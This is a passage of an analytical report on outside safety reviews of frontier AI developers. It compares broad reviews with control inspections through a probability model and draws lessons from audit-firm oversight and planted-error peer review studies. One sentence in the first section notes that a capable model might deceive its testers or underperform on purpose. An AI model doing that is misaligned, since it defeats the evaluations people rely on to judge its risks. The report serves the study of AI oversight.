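# What third-party safety reviews of AI developers can reveal, and how the format of the review changes it

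## What a safety review can tell an outsider

In a third-party safety review, people who do not work for an AI developer examine its models, safeguards or internal practices. The developers reviewed build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Reviewers look for dangers such as a model helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, being stolen, or behaving in ways that neither the company nor its users intended. They come from non-profit organisations, private firms and government institutes. The practice is young, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes little consensus on how reviewers should work, how much they should examine, or how the results should be published and acted on.

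An outsider is anyone who must rely on the published result of a review because they cannot see the evidence behind it. This includes nearly all of the insurers, business customers, legislators and members of the public who have a stake in these reviews. How much an outsider learns depends heavily on the reviewer's brief. A company or regulator can ask the reviewer to assess whether the developer's work is safe and its reasoning sound, or only whether the developer does what it claims to do.

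### Evidence that stays inside the company

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to some of its internal material. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the list: model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and conversations with the researchers and engineers who did the work. Other outsiders have to work without these. Some critics thought the agreement still gave too little access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack, where employees talk to one another.

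Developers publish a good deal about safety, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), this material rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds in other conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. The paper surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user. Those with deeper access usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers had considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. System cards, the documents developers publish about new models, sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Several of the researchers behind the paper work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain from more demand for them, but any reader of system cards can check the gaps they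 list.

More openness would close only part of the gap, because some secrecy is justified. A detailed account of a safeguard is useful to people who want to break it. Brundage and colleagues also expect private evidence to matter more over time. A developer may run its most dangerous systems only in-house, or sell versions with fewer guardrails to selected customers, and testing the public product won't reveal them. As systems come to combine several interacting models, the final answer reveals less about how the system produced it. A capable enough model might also deceive its testers or underperform on purpose.

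Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports, which are written arguments, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. It calls a report "significantly redacted" if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. When such a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic commits to a full external review, in which the reviewer reads the material withheld from the public and publishes an opinion on it.

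### Broad reviews and control inspections

In a broad review, experts judge the overall quality of a developer's safety work or argument and may raise any problem they see. This is similar to a house survey in which the surveyor is told only to report what is wrong with the building. He may find damp or an extension with no foundations, but he may also miss a cracked drain because nothing prompted him to look there.

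In a control inspection, the reviewer checks whether specified procedures exist and whether people follow them, but does not judge whether they are the right ones. For an AI company, the reviewer checks its stated controls, which are the procedures and safeguards it has said in writing that it applies. The review is similar to a technician's check that every fire extinguisher on a building plan is in place and has a current service tag. The technician does not assess whether the building also needs sprinklers.

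Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. External reviewers of a risk report comment on the strength of its reasoning, any key claims they dispute and ways to reduce the risk further. About once a year, the company also commissions a third party to assess whether it kept to the policy's main procedural commitments, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The compliance reviewer would have no grounds to object if staff followed every step for drafting, approving and circulating a risk report but got the risk estimate badly wrong. An external reviewer of the report itself might approve its reasoning even though a safeguard it relies on has not been switched on.

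Few reviews are purely exploratory or purely structured. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk on how people assess AI systems, the speaker places most efforts on a spectrum from exploratory work, which has no preset boundaries, to structured work within a defined framework. The argument for exploratory work is that a checklist can't include a problem nobody has thought of yet. Brundage and colleagues make a related distinction between evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or an organisation, and verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. A control inspection verifies claims of the form "we do this". A broad reviewer usually verifies some claims and then asks whether those claims would be enough even if true.

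In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions of outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The Forum is an industry body whose members include AI companies that undergo these assessments.

Confirmation means examining how the developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow from them. Assessors may rerun a test, which often reveals coding errors or shows that the results depend unexpectedly on how a prompt is worded. They may ask whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. What the Forum calls a holistic review is the closest the scheme comes to a broad review. In it, assessors examine the whole argument from test results to the decision to release a model, looking for unstated assumptions and for places where the developer has treated a lack of evidence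 of danger as evidence of safety.

Control inspections fit less neatly into the Frontier Model Forum's account. The Forum classes checking a developer's evaluations against its internal requirements as confirmation, but it leaves out regulatory compliance assessments. Still, one of the limits it lists for holistic review is a decent argument for inspections. The Forum notes that documents describe the design a company intended, and that a reviewer who works from them has a limited view of how the system runs in practice. An inspector who asks for logs and watches the procedure in use can see some of what that reviewer misses.

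The Forum uses "robustness" for tests that check the developer's claims with methods the developer did not use. Outside assessors bring their own test suites or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. These tests can reveal a danger that the company's methods would have missed, but the result depends on the testers' skill, and few people have both that skill and knowledge of a field such as biological weapons. A broad review may include such tests, though a reviewer can also judge a safety argument without testing the model.

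The Forum uses the term "supplementation" for when outside experts add to the developer's own capacity. For example, biosecurity specialists might design a test that the company lacks the knowledge to design itself. Because these experts help produce the safety work, an outsider gets no independent opinion of it.

### How much a clean report should reassure

Suppose a developer's safety work may contain one particular serious weakness. The weakness becomes public through a review only if three things happen. It has to lie within what the reviewer examines, and the probability of that is the review's coverage. The reviewer has to notice it, given that it lies there, which is the detection rate. And it has to appear in what the reviewer publishes, given that the reviewer noticed it, which is the disclosure rate. The probability q that the weakness reaches outsiders is the product:

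q = coverage × detection rate × disclosure rate

Each rate is conditional on the step before it, so the multiplication does not require the three to be independent of one another.

A clean report is a published review that names no serious weakness. Let p be the probability that an outsider gave to the weakness before reading the review, and assume that reviewers raise no false alarms. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the weakness is there in spite of the clean report:

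p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the chance that the weakness exists and goes unreported. The denominator adds the chance that there was nothing to report.

The figures in this example are invented to show how the formula behaves. Suppose p is 30%. The broad review has a coverage of 0.8, because its experts may look almost anywhere. Its detection rate is 0.4, because they have much to read and no list to work from, and its disclosure rate is 0.8, because some of what they find involves secrets. That makes q = 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.256. Among 1,000 developers, 300 would have the weakness, and reviewers would publish it for about 77 of them. The other 223 would get clean reports, as would the 700 developers without the weakness. For an outsider who sees a clean report, the chance that the developer has the weakness is therefore 223 in 923, or 24.2%.

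Comparing a record with a written rule is comparatively easy, so we assume the control inspection has a detection rate of 0.9. With a coverage of only 0.3 and a disclosure rate of 1.0, q = 0.3 × 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.27, and the probability of a problem after a clean report is 23.8%.

| Review | Coverage | Detection rate | Disclosure rate | q | Chance of the weakness after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
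| Broad review | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.256 | 24.2% |
| Control inspection | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Control inspection, for a weakness inside the stated controls | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 4.1% |
| Control inspection, for a weakness outside them | 0 | any | any | 0 | 30% |

Overall, the two formats give almost the same result, and neither has moved the outsider far from the 30% she started with. But the inspection's 23.8% is an average over two very different situations. If the weakness she has in mind would lie inside the stated controls, such as an access restriction the company announced but never enforced, coverage is 1 and a clean inspection brings her from 30% down to 4.1%. If it would lie outside them, coverage is zero and she stays at 30%. A badly designed control that staff follow exactly also counts as outside, because the inspector's job doesn't include criticising the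 control itself. In every 1,000 developers, 219 have a weakness that the inspection misses, and 210 of those weaknesses lie outside the stated controls.

The inspection and the broad review also need different improvements. With these numbers, raising the inspection's detection rate to a perfect 1.0 would lower the figure only from 23.8% to 23.1%, while doubling its coverage would lower it to 16.5%. The broad review is weak on detection, and doubling its detection rate to 0.8 would bring its figure to 17.3%. Detection depends partly on access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites research suggesting that assessors who can see only a model's outputs under-detect risks.

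Disclosure is the factor that outsiders are least able to judge. Developers often have a right of publication review, which lets them read a reviewer's text before release and ask for changes, or in some agreements block it. If that right cut the broad review's disclosure rate from 0.8 to 0.4, a clean report would leave a 27.2% chance of a problem instead of 24.2%, though its wording might be identical. Anthropic's policy forbids external reviewers of its risk reports to reveal confidential information, but otherwise leaves them free to publish, including any concerns about how the company behaved during the review. The policy doesn't promise that anything from the annual compliance review will be published, so the example's disclosure rate of 1.0 is too high for at least one real inspection.

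None of this helps an outsider who does not know what the reviewer examined. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations ask evaluators working inside AI companies to tell the public how they worked, what they found, what the company let them see and on what terms they were there. They also ask that evaluators keep full editorial control. In terms of the model, the signatories want outsiders to be able to estimate coverage and detection, and want to prevent the developer from influencing the disclosure rate.

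### Informing outsiders and improving the developer

A review can also make a developer safer without telling the public anything. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests of models by two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two bodies found safety problems, and the developers dealt with them before releasing the models. The prospect of an independent review may have a similar effect if it leads a company to spend more on safeguards early on.

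In the model, a review informs outsiders through q and improves developers through p. Of the 300 weak developers in the example, broad reviewers would notice the weakness in 96 and publish it for 77. Only the reviewer and the company would know about the other 19. If the company fixes the weakness, the public is safer but doesn't know it. If the company does nothing, the public sees a clean report on a developer the reviewer knows is weak. The prospect of a review can also lead developers to improve before it begins. If a third of the weak developers fix their weaknesses in advance, p falls from 30% to 20%, and the chance that a developer with a clean broad review is weak falls from 24.2% to 15.7%. An outsider who doesn't know that p has fallen will still put that chance at 24.2%.

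A review may also fail to improve anything. A 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*.

The two effects can reinforce each other. Brundage and colleagues argue that where buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careless one can make the same claims at lower cost. A credible published audit would let customers and insurers reward the better company, which would give the others a reason to catch up. Brundage and colleagues also note that an audit meant to support a private decision requires less evidence than one meant to convince people who distrust the company, which is part of their case for grading audits by level of assurance. A reviewer whose main purpose is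 to help the developer can do useful work in confidence, but that work is of little use to outsiders until someone publishes it.

The distinction matters most when reviews repeat over several years and the number of reported weaknesses falls. An outsider cannot tell from the published counts alone whether the developer has improved or the reviewer has begun to look in fewer places, notice less or publish less.

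## Audit firms in the United States: from peer review to government inspection

A company whose shares trade on a US stock exchange must have an outside audit firm check its accounts. Investors see the auditor's signature but not the work behind it, so an audit is about as hard for them to judge as an AI company's safety testing is for its customers. From the late 1970s, audit firms reviewed one another. Since 2004, a board created by Congress has carried out full inspections of the firms that audit public companies, and it publishes a different kind of report from the peer reviews. Researchers have hundreds of peer review reports and hundreds of inspection reports, along with records of what clients did after reading them.

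The move from peer review to government inspection is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the format of a review, but the effects of each change are hard to separate. Congress changed who does the reviewing and what they publish, and the profession then changed which audits its own reviewers looked at. The analogy with AI is also imperfect. Reviewers can check an audit against detailed professional standards, and a client unhappy with its auditor can choose from hundreds of other firms, whereas frontier AI has few agreed standards and only a handful of developers.

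### How audit firms reviewed one another

Peer review began partly as a response to the threat of government inspection. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) traces it to a series of accounting frauds uncovered in the 1970s, after which a Senate subcommittee called for a public inspection programme. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's association, set up a voluntary peer review programme in 1977, but too few firms joined for it to have much effect. More corporate failures followed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock markets, threatened to start its own inspections. In 1988 the AICPA's members voted to make review compulsory, which they had rejected in an earlier vote. Firms that audited public companies then had to undergo a review every three years, and the AICPA published the results.

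A firm could ask the AICPA to assemble a review team, go through an association of accounting firms, or pick another audit firm itself. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, studied 1,001 reviews, 914 of them done by another audit firm. The AICPA did not allow two firms to review each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no pair that had. The reviewers interviewed staff and read the working papers, which are the auditor's record of its tests and evidence, for a sample of audits. They had to judge both whether the firm's quality control system was adequately designed and whether staff followed it. Because reviewers judged the design, peer review is closer to a broad review than to a control inspection, although reviewers did work from a list of topics, including independence from clients, training and the acceptance of new business.

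At the end of a peer review, the reviewers gave an opinion on the firm as a whole. An unmodified opinion could still list "significant" weaknesses, meaning there was more than a remote possibility that the firm had departed from professional standards. If there was evidence that it had, the weakness was "serious" and the reviewers gave a modified opinion or, in very bad cases, an adverse one. In one review that ended in an adverse opinion, the reviewers judged five of the six audits they examined to be substandard. Every unmodified opinion was a clean report in the sense that it named no serious weakness. Auditing researchers use "clean opinion" only for unmodified opinions that list no weaknesses at all.

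The AICPA did not let peer reviewers test any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, which excluded some of the work most likely to be bad. Löhlein also describes a survey by Russell and Armitage (2006) in which almost half of the reviewed firms said they had worked on the selected files before handing them over. A fifth had been able to choose which audits were reviewed, and most of those firms had picked ones unlikely to draw criticism.

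### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In December 2001 Deloitte & Touche issued a clean peer review of Arthur Andersen. Andersen was the auditor of Enron, an energy company then in the middle of an accounting scandal, and soon afterwards admitted shredding documents from the Enron audit. It also audited WorldCom, the telecommunications company at the centre of the next major accounting scandal. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) cites the view that Deloitte's report helped end self-regulation. The Public Oversight Board, which supervised the peer review programme, conceded in 2002 that many people saw peer review as "you scratch my back, I'll scratch yours".

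Reviewers can miss one failure and still have a decent detection rate. But peer review reports did not list the audits the reviewers had sampled, so a reader of Deloitte's report could not tell whether the firm's team had never opened the Enron files, had opened them and missed the problem, or had noticed something and left it out.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget, which public companies pay for through a levy. The board picks its own inspectors, who cannot be current employees of an audit firm. Some accounting scholars thought this made reviewers more independent but less expert, since peer reviewers had been practising auditors with up-to-date knowledge of the work. The PCAOB answered that its inspectors had an average of 12 years' experience in public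 practice. It inspects the firms with the most public clients every year and the others every three years.

Under Section 104 of the Act, the board may publish inspectors' criticisms of a firm's quality control system only if the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. When Hilary and Lennox asked the PCAOB for the reason, they learned only that Congress had decided it. The rule gives firms a good reason to repair their systems quickly, but it also keeps any defect repaired in time out of the board's public reports, however good the inspectors are at finding such defects. According to Löhlein, every inspection of the four largest firms had found quality control defects, and most of these never became public.

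| | Peer review | PCAOB inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | Usually the reviewed firm | The PCAOB |
| Who does the work | Practising auditors, usually from another firm | PCAOB staff |
| What they examine | The quality control system and a sample of audits; from 2004, no audits of public companies | The quality control system and a sample of audits of public companies |
| Overall opinion on the firm | Unmodified, modified or adverse | None |
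| Published defects in audits | Weaknesses that affect the firm's audits generally | Each serious defect in the sampled audits |
| Published defects in quality control | All that the reviewers report | Only those the firm fails to fix within 12 months |

PCAOB inspectors do more than check a firm's controls. They also open real audits and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its conclusion. Lennox and Pittman cite a study by Hermanson and colleagues (2007) of 316 reports on small firms, in which four fifths of the defects came from insufficient testing of the figures in the accounts. In 22 of the reports, the inspection had led a client to correct accounts it had already published. An inspector who only checked that staff had filled in the firm's own forms would probably have missed many of these problems. Reviewers look at many of the same things in both kinds of review, and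 the larger difference is in what readers get to see.

### Whether clients acted on peer reviews

Companies have reason to want a good auditor, because lenders and shareholders provide money on better terms when they trust the accounts. If clients learn something new about the quality of audit firms from reviews, firms with good reviews should gain clients and firms with bad ones should lose them. Hilary and Lennox tested this on reviews from 1997 to 2003 by counting the public companies that each audit firm gained or lost in the 12 months after its review. They excluded Andersen, as well as clients that an auditor had dropped, since a careful firm may resign from a risky client.

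Three quarters of the firms had no net change in their number of clients, because changing auditors is expensive and most of these firms had few public clients. Among the rest, the number of clients rose by 3.5% on average after a clean opinion, fell by 0.3% after an unmodified opinion that listed weaknesses, and fell by 6.8% after a modified or adverse one. Of the 41 firms with a modified or adverse opinion, 12 had a net loss of clients and two had a net gain.

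Hilary and Lennox give two reasons to doubt that clients were just leaving firms that everyone already knew to be poor. First, opinions had no significant link with client gains and losses in the year before publication. Second, clients reacted to weaknesses they could not have noticed, such as a failure to keep a list of companies in which the firm's staff may not invest, but not to weaknesses visible in the accounts. The researchers sorted the weaknesses into visible and invisible themselves, and their sorting was partly subjective.

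They also found that reviewers were more lenient with firms they did not compete against, as critics of the system would have expected. A clean opinion from a distant firm was therefore less reliable than one from a nearby rival, and clients could not easily adjust for this.

### What the inspection reports left out

Lennox and Pittman extended this work to 1,982 peer reviews issued up to the end of 2007 and compared them with the first 545 PCAOB inspection reports. Peer reviewers seldom gave unfavorable opinions; 96.8% of their opinions were unmodified, 54 were modified and 10 were adverse. But nearly half of the unmodified opinions mentioned at least one weakness, and reviewers listed 1,947 weaknesses across the whole sample.

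Of the 1,947 weaknesses listed in the peer reviews, 654 concerned quality control and 1,293 concerned the conduct of audits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. If that rule had applied to the peer reviews and the firms had fixed everything in time, a third of the published weaknesses would have been withheld. All 731 weaknesses listed in the public part of the PCAOB reports concerned the conduct of audits.

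PCAOB reports listed an average of 1.34 weaknesses, compared with 0.98 in peer reviews, but the two counts measure different things. Peer reviewers report problems that run through a firm's work, while the PCAOB lists every serious defect in each audit it samples. A large firm therefore gets a longer list just because inspectors examine more of its audits. Firms with at least 100 public clients averaged 10.5 weaknesses and firms with one public client averaged 0.48, although much research finds that large firms do better audits. The PCAOB did not disclose how many audits it had sampled at the large firms, so readers could not convert the count into a rate.

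To compare the reactions of clients, Lennox and Pittman gave each firm a score for the 12 months after its report:

score = ln(1 + clients gained) − ln(1 + clients lost)

Adding one allows for firms that gained or lost nobody, and the logarithm keeps a few very large firms from dominating the average. A positive score means a net gain.

| Published result | Average score |
|---|---|
| Peer review, unmodified, no weaknesses | +0.085 |
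| Peer review, unmodified, at least one weakness | +0.039 |
| Peer review, modified or adverse | −0.176 |
| PCAOB report, no weaknesses | +0.091 |
| PCAOB report, one weakness | +0.054 |
| PCAOB report, several weaknesses | −0.022 |

The differences between the three groups of peer reviews are all statistically significant, but those between the PCAOB groups are not significant at the usual 5% level. Lennox and Pittman looked for an effect in many other ways. They divided the number of weaknesses by the number of audits sampled, separated severe defects from mild ones, analyzed large and small firms separately, and dropped the reports that 86 firms had publicly disputed. None of these changes altered the result, and they concluded that clients did not find the inspection reports informative.

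That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the numbers support. The PCAOB scores fall in the expected order, and the gap between firms with no weaknesses and firms with several narrowly misses statistical significance. In the model that controls for firm size, lawsuits and earlier gains and losses, the estimated effect of listed weaknesses is −0.054 for PCAOB reports, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, of about −0.155 to +0.047. That interval includes the corresponding estimate for peer reviews before 2004, which is −0.092. The two counts of weaknesses differ in kind, but even setting that aside, the data do not rule out that clients reacted to PCAOB reports about as strongly as they once had to peer reviews.

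Lennox and Pittman also compare peer reviews before and after 2004, when the AICPA's reviewers left the audits of public companies to the PCAOB and began to look mainly at those of private companies. Under the old format, firms with a modified or adverse opinion scored 0.251 lower than firms with an unmodified one, which means their ratio of clients gained to clients lost (with one added to each) was 22% lower. Under the new format they scored only 0.051 lower, a 5% difference in the ratio. The number of listed weaknesses also stopped predicting client moves after the change, but the evidence that this effect shrank is weaker. The decline was significant only at the 10% level in one version of the test and not even at that level in another. All the estimates for modified or adverse opinions rest on 64 cases.

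The AICPA narrowed only the set of audits that reviewers opened. Reviewers still judged the design of the quality control system and gave an overall opinion. The clients in the study were all public companies, and they paid less attention to a review once it no longer covered work done for companies like them. This is good evidence that readers care about coverage, but it can't show whether experts with an open brief tell outsiders more than inspectors with a checklist, so it doesn't prove that narrowing a review of an AI company makes it less informative.

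Lennox and Pittman examined the missing disclosures by using the peer reviews to estimate separately how clients reacted to weaknesses in quality control and in the conduct of audits. Each step up in quality control weaknesses (on a logarithmic scale) lowered a firm's score by 0.089. For weaknesses in the conduct of audits, the figure was 0.042, which is not reliably different from zero. A modified or adverse overall opinion lowered the score by 0.182. Clients had therefore reacted most clearly to the overall opinion and the quality control findings, neither of which appears in an ordinary public PCAOB report.

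This explanation for the lack of response to the PCAOB's reports is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody has observed how clients respond to a PCAOB report that includes the unpublished parts. Lennox and Pittman also do not report a test of whether their two estimates differ from each other, and the margins of error overlap widely. If they are right, the problem is the Act's rules on publication, not the work of the inspectors, who examined quality control and recorded what they found.

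### Changing reviewers and leaving the programme

Audit firms took peer reviews seriously enough to avoid reviewers who had criticised them. Lennox and Pittman examined 907 pairs of consecutive reviews of the same firm. Firms changed reviewers after 32% of unmodified opinions and after 18 of the 26 modified or adverse opinions (69%). A long list of weaknesses did not by itself make a change significantly more likely, so firms were apparently reacting to the overall opinion. Weak evidence suggests that the tactic worked. Lennox and Pittman estimated that firms would have received worse opinions had they made the opposite choice about switching, but this result is significant only at the 10% level.

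The 18 firms' switching is less of a danger to outsiders than its effect on the reviewers who saw it happen. A reviewer who hopes to be hired again has a reason to write "unmodified" and put the criticism lower down. This may partly explain why so few opinions were modified, though most firms may also have deserved to pass. Anantharaman (2012), cited by Löhlein, found that firms that chose their own reviewers got more favourable reviews than firms reviewed by a team from the AICPA. But better firms may have been more likely to choose their own reviewers. Telling whether lenient reviewers or better firms explain the result takes an experiment, such as one with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

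After PCAOB inspections began, firms with public clients could give up peer review altogether, and many did. The number of peer review reports fell from 316 in 2004 to 249 in 2006 and 11 in 2007. Among 981 firms reviewed between 2002 and 2004, those that received a modified or adverse opinion had about six times the odds of leaving. Firms tended to stay until their first PCAOB inspection and leave afterward. Lennox and Pittman interpret this as a sign that firms used a last peer review as practice for the inspection. The largest firms were more likely to stay.

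These departures make it harder to compare peer reviews before and after 2004. If the worst firms leave, those that remain are more alike, and clients learn less from a review about how they differ. Lennox and Pittman partly tested this by excluding firms that had stopped auditing public companies, and peer reviews as a whole still predicted client moves. That test does not address firms that kept their public clients and gave up only the peer reviews.

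The PCAOB seems to have found the old peer reviews useful, and apparently inspected the firms with the worst results first. Of the firms it inspected in 2004 that had already had a peer review, 12.2% had received a modified or adverse opinion. The share was 2.9% among those inspected in 2005 and zero among those inspected in 2006 or 2007. Its inspectors also found more weaknesses at firms that peer reviewers had criticised, so inspectors and peer reviewers agreed to some extent about which firms were poor.

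### Whether the reviews tracked or improved audit quality

The evidence so far rests on what clients did, which is an imperfect gauge of audit quality. Clients may misread a report or never open it, and some may prefer a lax auditor. Lennox and Pittman excluded 484 dismissals in which the client's own filings disclosed some sign of trouble, such as illegal acts or a dispute over the accounts, and the results did not change. But that check addresses only clients who had something to hide, not those who misjudged what they read.

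Gunny and Zhang compared the reviews with the accounts that the firms had audited and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, they looked for signs of poor auditing, such as abnormal accruals (accounting adjustments that can shift profit from one year to another), later corrections, and profits that only just met analysts' forecasts. They found that PCAOB reports distinguished good audit firms from bad ones, but found no evidence that peer review opinions did. Löhlein notes that this link between PCAOB reports and audit quality did not hold for auditors' readiness to warn that a client might go out of business, and that Gunny and Zhang did not find it among the large firms, which audit most of the stock market by value.

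Both pairs of researchers could be right. A list of botched audits might contain real information about a firm but be hard for clients to use without an overall verdict or a sample size. It is harder to explain why clients would follow peer reviews that were unrelated to audit quality, and other evidence suggests that the two were related. Hilary and Lennox found that firms with clean peer review opinions were less likely to have clients whom the SEC had pursued over misleading accounts, although the SEC may have used the opinions to decide where to look. Casterella and colleagues (2009), using data from a company that insures audit firms, found that the number of weaknesses in a peer review was associated with malpractice claims.

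Few of the 47 studies in Löhlein's survey seem to support Lennox and Pittman. Daugherty and colleagues (2011) found that clients were more likely to dismiss auditors whose PCAOB reports listed deficiencies. Abbott and colleagues (2013) found the same for small auditors when the report described a breach of accounting rules. Offermanns and Peek (2011) found that when the PCAOB published a report on an audit firm, the share prices of the firm's clients moved a little under a third as much as they do on earnings announcements. As for peer reviews, surveys and experiments mostly suggest that bankers and company boards ignored them, at least after review became compulsory. Löhlein concludes that outside readers do not seem to have found either kind of report very useful.

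There is better evidence that inspections improved audits than that the reports informed anyone. Carcello and colleagues (2011), cited by Löhlein, found that abnormal accruals fell among clients of the four largest firms after the PCAOB's first inspection and again after its second. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that almost half of small audit firms stopped auditing public companies between 2002 and 2004, and that the firms that left were of lower quality. But many other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect in the same years, and any of them might have contributed to these changes.

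In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) tried to separate the effect of the inspections from that of the rest of the Act. They measured how far a company's share price moves when it announces profits that differ from expectations. If investors trust the accounts more, the same surprise should move the price further. The PCAOB inspected audit firms at different times, so the researchers could compare companies whose auditor had just been inspected with companies whose auditor was still waiting. They also used foreign companies listed in the US, whose auditors were not included in the first inspections, as a control group. Price reactions grew after the inspections began, mainly among profitable companies.

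This is evidence about trust, not directly about audit quality, and two of the three researchers worked with the PCAOB, one as a research fellow and one as an adviser. Still, it suggests that investors may trust accounts more because they know somebody is inspecting the auditors, even if no single report helps them tell one firm from another. The studies of client moves could not have detected this effect. On this reading, the inspections would have lowered the chance that any given firm had a weakness without much raising the chance that outsiders heard of it.

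Peer reviews and PCAOB inspections both found fewer faults over time. In figures collected by Löhlein, the average number of weaknesses in unmodified peer reviews fell from 3.06 in the early and mid-1980s to 1.04 around the turn of the century. Firms may have improved their audits, but they may also have learned to prepare for reviews and inspections. Researchers have raised the possibility that some tidied their working papers to suit the inspectors. The inspectors may also have changed what they looked for.

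The same doubt applies to the latest figures. The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the audit profession, reports in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that deficiencies at the six largest international networks fell 13% in a year, and treats this as progress. It also points out that only one of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led to a correction of the client's accounts. This is a fair point, because a deficiency usually means that the auditor signed off without enough evidence, not that the accounts were false. But the accounts may have been right regardless of the auditor's work, so the figure is weak evidence that the other audits were sound.

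The PCAOB has made its reports somewhat easier to interpret by including statistical information in all of them since 2010. According to the Center, the board still warns readers that its reports are not full assessments of firms or a way to rank them, partly because inspectors concentrate on selected audits and areas of risk. The Center now asks for more consistent and useful reports and more attention to quality control systems. Lennox and Pittman went further in 2010. Though cautious because the system was so new, they suggested that the PCAOB publish an overall evaluation of each firm, its quality control weaknesses and the number of audits sampled.

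## How many errors scientific peer reviewers find

Nobody knows how many weaknesses the reviewers of American audit firms missed, because nobody has a full list of the weaknesses that were there. Any count of the problems in an AI company's risk report, such as the counts from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the same limitation. Scientific journals can estimate the detection rate directly. An editor can deliberately put errors into a paper, send it to the journal's usual reviewers and count how many they mention.

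### Papers with planted errors

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. None found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a later overview.

The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, ran a longer test. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published reports of randomised controlled trials (studies that assign participants to groups by chance), removed the authors' names, changed the titles and put nine major and five minor errors into each. Just over 600 reviewers agreed to take part, a little under half of those considered. They knew the papers belonged to a study, had three weeks for each one and were not paid.

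*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a second analysis of the trial, reported that the average reviewer found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). The rise doesn't show that reviewers improve with practice, because some had received training by then and the weaker ones had dropped out. Those who stopped after the first paper had found 2.11 of its major errors, against 2.67 for those who continued.

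Reviewers varied a great deal in how many major errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of scholarly publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, so a reviewer one standard deviation below the average found fewer than one major error. An editor who relies on a single reviewer may get one who finds that few.

In all three papers, reviewers caught biased randomisation, a basic flaw in how the trial assigned people to groups, more often than any other error. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to expect reviewers to notice most major errors, especially those related to a study's context.

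These counts may understate what reviewers can find. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, reviewed a paper with eight planted errors in a *BMJ* test, apparently the one by Godlee and colleagues. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled telling the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more. The editors never asked her to. She is sure that many other reviewers responded in much the same way. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to justify rejecting a paper.

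Early stopping can't fully explain the low scores, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had less reason to stop, yet found fewer errors than those who recommended it. Their reports also matter most to an outsider, because they come closest to approving a bad paper. The artificial setting doesn't seem to explain the low scores either. Godlee and colleagues did not tell one group of reviewers that they were in a study, and found no significant differences between any of the groups.

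Reviewers were better at judging whether a paper should be rejected than at finding its errors. Untrained reviewers found only 24% of the major errors in the second *BMJ* paper, yet 76% of them recommended rejection, which Schroter and colleagues considered the right answer. If a reviewer has a 24% chance of spotting each error, independently of the others, the chance of spotting at least one is over 90% in a paper with nine major errors, but only 24% in a paper with one. So even a mediocre reviewer doing a broad review will probably catch a safety argument with serious faults throughout, but an argument with a single serious fault has a good chance of passing.

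A detection rate of 0.3 is also lower than the 0.4 invented for the earlier example of a broad review. Using 0.3 in that example would raise the chance of a weakness after a clean report from 24.2% to 25.7%.

### Changing how reviewers work

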